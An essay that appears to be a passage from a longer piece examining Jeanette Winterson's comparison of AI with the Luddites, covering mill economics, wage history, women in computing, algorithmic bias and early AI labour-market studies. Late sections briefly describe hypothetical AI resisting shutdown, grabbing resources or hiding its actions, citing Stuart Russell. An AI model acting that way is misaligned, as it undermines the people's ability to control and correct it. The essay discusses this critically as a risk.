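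She also said that the novelist Elizabeth Gaskell went into a Manchester factory and reported, "I've seen hell, and it is white." The line comes from the BBC's 2004 adaptation of Gaskell's *North and South* (1855), not from the novel itself. In the adaptation, the heroine, Margaret Hale, writes it to her cousin after seeing the cotton fluff filling the air of a mill.

Gaskell's own version is less quotable but more useful to Winterson. In the novel, a young woman named Bessy Higgins is dying from the fluff she breathed in the carding room, where machines comb raw cotton. She explains that a large wheel can draw the dust away, but it costs five or six hundred pounds and "brings in no profit", so few owners install one. The machine would have protected the workers, but the owners chose not to pay for it. This is fiction, though Gaskell lived in Manchester and knew its working families.

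### The machine that does the work of eight

Winterson summed up the Luddites' story with an example in which someone invents a machine that "does the work of eight men", and the owner dismisses seven of them and pays the eighth half his wages. Then, she said, people wonder why everybody is starving and wants to smash things. Byron had made a similar point in the Lords about the wide frames, on which "one man performed the work of many".

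If each man earned 1 a week, the weekly wage bill would fall from 8 to 0.5. The machine makes as much cloth as the eight men did, so the question is who receives the other 7.5.

Some of the saved wages pay for the machine. Suppose that the eight men made eight rolls of cloth a week, and that materials cost 8 on top of their wages of 8. Each roll then cost 2. If the machine costs 1.5 a week in coal, repairs and repayments, the new total is 0.5 for wages + 8 for materials + 1.5 for the machine = 10, or 1.25 a roll. That leaves a saving of 6 a week. An owner who goes on selling at the old price keeps all of it as profit. But if rivals buy the same machine and compete, the price moves towards 1.25, and most of the 6 goes to cloth buyers. The workers get a share only if they can bargain for it or if employers have to compete for them.

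Competition also limited what employers could choose, whereas the "you" in Winterson's story sounds like one person making a mean choice. Randall describes small Yorkshire master dressers who bought shearing frames reluctantly because the big mills were undercutting them. One of them, James Brook of Honley, took his new frame apart for fear of the Luddites, but they came and smashed it anyway. In Nottingham, many hosiers agreed to pay the old prices, but the agreement collapsed because others ignored it. An employer who shared the 7.5 could have gone out of business, which is why the knitters wanted a law.

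Winterson also leaves out that cheaper cloth sells better, so the owner may need more workers. Each man now makes eight rolls instead of one, so if sales double, there is work for two. All eight get their jobs back only if sales rise from 8 rolls to 64. Even then, at half pay, their wages total 4 instead of 8. Cheaper cloth makes up for some of that loss, but a weaver's family spent most of its money on food.

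People were already arguing in 1812 about whether machinery created work. Lauderdale, who sided with Byron on the bill, told the Lords that better machinery raised the demand for labour "in a very short time". A Manchester handbill signed "An Old Weaver", now in The National Archives, claimed that four times as many spinners and weavers had work as before machinery was invented. It added that cheap thread meant more weaving and cheap weaving meant more spinning. This was partly true, because spinning machines had given handloom weavers plenty of work before power looms began to replace them. But the handbill explained the extra jobs by saying that "your little children, by the help of machinery, can earn their own livelihood", and jobs for children would have been little comfort to a skilled man without work.

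Byron said that if trade had been better, the new frames might have helped the master without hurting the servant. But with goods "rotting in warehouses" and no prospect of exporting them, cheaper production could not create enough demand to give the men their jobs back.

### What happened to wages and jobs

Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. The share of national income going to profits grew. Allen named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

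In Allen's account, new technology made capital more valuable and raised profits, and owners reinvested enough of those profits to pay for the growth that later raised wages. On this view, the early inequality was part of how the economy grew, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who believes that the same growth could have come with a fairer division of the gains. But Allen's model assumes that the savings came from property owners, so it does not show that a fairer division was impossible.

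Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson were more optimistic, calculating in 1983 that the real wages of manual workers nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein built new series for wages and prices, and in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) he found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. The dispute is largely about what workers paid for food, rent and clothes. But even on Lindert and Williamson's figures, the large gains came after 1820, too late to help the men who broke frames in 1812.

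National averages also don't show what happened in particular trades. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) that cotton became one of Britain's largest industries while the real wages of cotton weavers failed to rise for decades. They argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks for workers or enough hiring elsewhere, and if workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. Handloom weavers had few new tasks, few openings elsewhere and little bargaining power. In 1826, Bolton had 6,000 handloom weavers, of whom 1,500 had no work and another 1,500 had only half their usual work.

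James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) makes the best case against Winterson's example. During the nineteenth century, machines eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, which is far more drastic than replacing seven men in eight. Sales therefore had to rise fiftyfold just to keep the same number of weavers at work. Yet the United States had four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it.

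Bessen's figures show that Winterson is wrong if she means that seven jobs in eight disappear for good. They are less useful for judging what happened to the seven men who lost those jobs, because he counted factory weavers, many of whom worked in new mills and had never woven at home, and the increase in their number took seventy years. A Yorkshire cropper who was 40 when he attacked Rawfolds would have been 68 in 1840, when wages begin to catch up in Allen's figures.

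## What does Winterson conclude about AI, and does the comparison hold?

Many workers who lost their trades to machines never saw their wages recover. Winterson's first conclusion from the mills is that nobody should have to wait that long again to benefit from progress. She told Walsh, in a conversation transcribed by UNSW Sydney, that progress takes a long time to filter through, but "we don't have to do that again". She had made the same demand in *12 Bytes*. Elkin quotes her hope that AI will benefit "society as a whole" and not "the self-entitled few", and lists the means as accountability, oversight, legislation and making Big Tech pay its taxes.

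### Sharing the gains

In Sydney, Winterson said she expected AI to eliminate many mid-level jobs, while leaving work for plumbers, gardeners and people at the top. She thought this would be a problem only if society failed to "share the goodies", and she mentioned a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

Such a payment would make up for some of the bargaining power that the handloom weavers lacked. The seven dismissed men in her example would receive it without asking an employer for anything, as long as the government could tax enough of the savings from the machine.

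Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, tested something similar in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50. The first group worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the second, so the money did not make most people give up work. But a payment to everyone would need much higher taxes and might change wages, and a trial of this size cannot measure either effect.

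Winterson thinks people want variety and meaning more than shorter hours, so money alone would not resolve her complaint about deadening work. A basic income might help indirectly, because someone who can afford to leave a bad job can ask for a better one.

She wants writers to have a share too. In *A writer's viewpoint*, her article about the OpenAI story, Winterson (2025) says that "tech bros need to pay for what they want". Keane mentions the biggest payment so far, Anthropic's agreement to pay authors at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. But that settlement concerned pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was fair use, so the case gave writers no general right to a share of the income from AI.

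### Who builds it, and who decides

Winterson's second conclusion comes from the history of women in computing. The shortage of women she asks about in her introduction used to be less severe. In the United States, women earned about 37% of computer science degrees in the mid-1980s but only about 18% by the early 2010s.

Besides Lovelace, the women Winterson writes about include the programmers Grace Hopper and Stephanie Shirley (Poole, 2021, *The AI future looks positively rosy*) and Katherine Johnson of NASA (Thomas-Corr, 2021, *Jeanette Winterson’s vision of the future of AI is messianic*).

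The clearest case of missing credit is ENIAC, an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in 1946. Its first programmers were six women, whom Boing Boing lists as Kathleen McNulty, Jean Jennings, Betty Snyder, Marlyn Wescoff, Ruth Lichterman and Frances Bilas. ENIAC had no programming language, so the women studied diagrams of the machine, broke each calculation into steps, and set switches and plugged in cables to make it carry them out. Jennings and Snyder prepared the program for the public demonstration, but nobody invited them to the dinner that followed.

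According to *The Age of Female Computers*, this division of labour let publicists and historians give most of the credit to John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, the men who built the hardware. The historian Janet Abbate, quoted in Trettien's *Abbate 2012*, also writes that the leaders of ENIAC and of Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, underestimated how much skill their female staff needed.

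Winterson concludes that a wider group of people should build AI, because the data and the design carry the bias of those who make them. Bias in the data is well documented. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained a recruiting tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon abandoned it. The tool learned this prejudice from the record of whom the company had hired, without anyone programming it, so a team with more women could have got the same result from the same CVs.

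But a different team might have thought to check. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini, who is Black, had begun this work after face-detection software failed to find her face. This example supports Winterson better than the general claim that male programmers make male machines.

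Her example of biased design is weaker. She told Walsh that, because men programmed them, chatbots don't hallucinate but "machinesplain", giving a confident answer when they don't know. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the cause is testing. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that doesn't. Walsh agreed with Winterson that the confidence was a design choice, and developers could change the scoring, but women who used the same tests would also get models that guess.

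Winterson also objects to how few people make the decisions about AI. She called its leaders a "secretive cabal" and a priesthood, and everyone else passive consumers. Walsh was less worried about secrecy, and said he could recreate ChatGPT himself if he had Sam Altman's billions. If he is right, hiring a wider range of people would not be enough, because the owners would still decide what to build. The ENIAC women, for example, programmed the machine but had no say over its purpose.

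She therefore wants the public to have influence rather than control, saying, "We can't control it." She complained that governments had failed to legislate against Big Tech, and Walsh replied that politicians were waking up. Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 took effect that December. The ban shows that a government can act against these companies, although it came many years after children started using their products.

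### "What values?"

Winterson usually attributes the danger of AI to people. In December 2023 she told The Irish Times that AI is a tool and said, "I am not afraid of technology: I am afraid of humans." In Penguin's *The human experience and AI with Jeanette Winterson*, a podcast about her ghost stories, she said all present AI belongs to a line of tools going back to the Industrial Revolution, but added that it could become "something very different". She also told The Irish Times that people should use AI while they still control it, since nobody knows how long that will last.

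Her optimism is largely about that later stage. Poole quotes her as expecting a true AI to be cleverer than humans but free of their greed, violence and status-seeking. In Sydney she said that AI has no skin colour or sex and nobody can bribe it with yachts. When people say we must align AI with our values, she looks at Gaza and Ukraine and asks, "what values?" She proposed that we "never mind aligning AI with our values" and let it do things differently.

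Winterson is right that human behaviour is a poor model for AI. An AI that copied people would also copy their wars, and people disagree about what it should do instead. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act on the aims and values people intend, take this problem seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between what people tell a machine to do, what they mean, what they choose, what is good for them and what is right. He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

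But an AI can be aligned with our values without copying our conduct. Winterson asks for an AI that would end suffering and share wealth. Those are values, and getting a machine to act on them is an alignment problem. Calling the machine "alternative" doesn't solve that problem, because an intelligence could differ from ours in countless ways, most of which wouldn't help us.

A machine without greed isn't necessarily safe, either. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. The robot has no fear of death, but it has a reason to stop anyone switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money and computing power would also be useful for almost any aim, so a machine could end up grabbing resources without any of the motives that Winterson dislikes in humans.

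Her own argument about data also counts against her, because if AI learns male bias from what people have written and done, it can learn greed and violence from the same material. She gave the best reply a little later, when she described Victor Frankenstein as a "deadbeat dad" who refuses to name or educate his creature and then runs away. On that reading, the creature turns murderous because nobody brought it up well, which is a reason to work harder on alignment.

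### The critics

Thomas-Corr thinks Winterson's book gives enough examples of technology firms behaving greedily and unethically "to cast serious doubt on her own thesis". Winterson could reply that her hopes are conditional. In the introduction on Penguin's site, she writes that connectivity could end our divisions "if we could get it right", and she wants laws because of the firms' bad behaviour. This resolves the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't explain who will make the firms obey, and Winterson herself said in Sydney that they keep escaping legislation.

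Thomas-Corr also accused her of falling for hype, and quoted a scientist who said the AI of the time was closer in brainpower to an earthworm than to a human. That complaint is much less convincing now. In 2021 Winterson expected rapid progress, and machines have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

Allington criticises Winterson's optimism on different grounds, saying it comes less from the evidence than "as a matter of choice". Winterson more or less agrees. Asked in Sydney why she was so optimistic, she joked that it was mental illness, then said that optimism was the only way she could have succeeded in her own life. More seriously, she argued that the way we live isn't a law of physics like gravity, so people can write "a better story". This is a good reason to try to change things, but it doesn't make success more likely than the evidence suggests. Allington points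 out that Mark Zuckerberg tells powerful stories too.

She repeats the defence in *One Aladdin Two Lamps*, published on 13 November 2025, which mixes memoir, argument and tales from the *Arabian Nights*. Briefly's *One Aladdin Two Lamps by Jeanette Winterson review* quotes her view that "without imagination nothing changes" and that an economy that "works for the many" is not a childish dream. Lawford (2025), in *Jeanette Winterson’s thousand and one yawns*, reports that Winterson reads the City of Brass, a splendid city full of corpses, as a story about AI, climate breakdown and Big Tech, and that she wants to tax the rich. Lawford found the politics banal and wished Winterson would get on with the tales.

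Winterson also worries about attention in her new book, *One Aladdin Two Lamps*. In a passage that Woodward quotes, she calls social media "weapons of mass distraction" that shrink the mind and make it harder to settle down with a demanding book. If she is right, the technology weakens the imagination that she relies on to change it.

That brings her closer to Keane, who objected in his lecture of October 2025 that technology is never neutral. He quotes her view that we need not fear technology because "it's how we use it that matters", and replies, following the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, that people's tools shape them. The Luddites' machines partly support both views. The wide frame did harm only when hosiers used it for cheap stockings, but the shearing frame threatened the croppers' skill whoever owned it. Winterson herself drops the idea of neutrality when she writes about sex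 robots, which can never say no.

Keane also says that Winterson neglects power, justice and democracy. This is too harsh, since Allington quotes her on Amazon, Google and Facebook: "This isn't wealth creation; it is wealth extraction." Five months before the lecture, she had also called for the basic income that Keane lists among his own remedies. He has a stronger case when he says that she writes "accountability matters" without explaining who would hold the companies to account or how.

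The history of the mills could have helped her there. In 1819 Parliament limited children's hours in cotton mills but left enforcement to local magistrates, and owners widely ignored the law. Under the Factory Act of 1833, the government appointed four paid inspectors who could enter mills and demand records. Four were far too few, but their reports gave Parliament evidence for later laws. The Act came 62 years after Richard Arkwright began his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford.

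### Jobs so far

Whether AI is repeating the story of the eight men is partly a question of fact, on which economists disagree. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed each age group from late 2022 to July 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after the economists allowed for changes affecting a whole firm. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed.

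In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, accountancy and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect larger than 1% on either. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached their pay. Someone who became 3% more productive would therefore earn about 0.1% to 0.2% more.

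In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues compared how fast Americans had moved between occupations since ChatGPT's release with how fast they moved when computers and the internet arrived. They found that the mix of jobs was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 13% fall in their employment would lower total employment by only about a quarter of 1%, which a national survey could easily miss. National averages hid what happened to the cotton weavers in the same way. The fall may also have other causes, because interest rates rose and technology firms began hiring less freely at about the same time.

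So far, the evidence fits only part of Winterson's example. The American figures suggest that some firms are taking on fewer beginners, but nobody has found these firms halving the wages of those who stay. The Danish figures support her point about how gains are shared, since workers received very little of the gains they produced for their employers. All three studies end by summer 2025, before the much more capable systems of 2026.

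### Is it faster this time?

Walsh thought AI would be as disruptive as the Industrial Revolution but much quicker. He said steam engines were large and knowledge travelled slowly, whereas a company can now release a language model overnight and have a billion customers. Winterson had written in *12 Bytes* that the great change would take "not the next 250 years, but the next 25".

They are plainly right about the spread of the technology. Edmund Cartwright patented his power loom in 1785. According to Edward Baines's history of the cotton trade (1835), Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users in under three years.

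Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that the effects will come as quickly. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on people and organisations, who have to change before they can make full use of it. Steam is a good precedent. Nicholas Crafts calculated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that it added little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's invention. The Danish workers also fit the pattern, since many had taken up chatbots but their pay and hours had not changed.

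A slow transformation can still hurt people quickly. A firm has to reorganise to get the most out of AI, but it can stop hiring graduates immediately. The knitters of 1811 were also in trouble long before machinery had transformed the economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would be wrong about the pace if AI began to do the reorganising itself. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence.

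### Looms had no aims

The comparison has a more basic limit than speed. A power loom could ruin a weaver only because its owner had bought it and set it to work. It could not pursue its own goals, hide what it was doing or resist being smashed. Everyone in 1812 knew who controlled the machines, and the quarrel was over who should benefit from them.

The Luddites' history is therefore useful for thinking about who owns AI and who shares in the earnings, which is mostly how Winterson uses it. It is little help in judging whether people can keep control of a very capable AI. If the public owned such a system and shared its earnings equally, that would meet her demands about the mills, but the system might still pursue something its owners never intended. Conversely, a perfectly obedient AI could make a few people rich and everyone else poor.

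Competition does play a similar part in both problems. An AI company that wants to spend another six months testing a model when its rivals won't wait is in much the same position as James Brook of Honley with his unwanted shearing frame. It also has the same reason as the Nottingham knitters to want a law that binds everyone at once.
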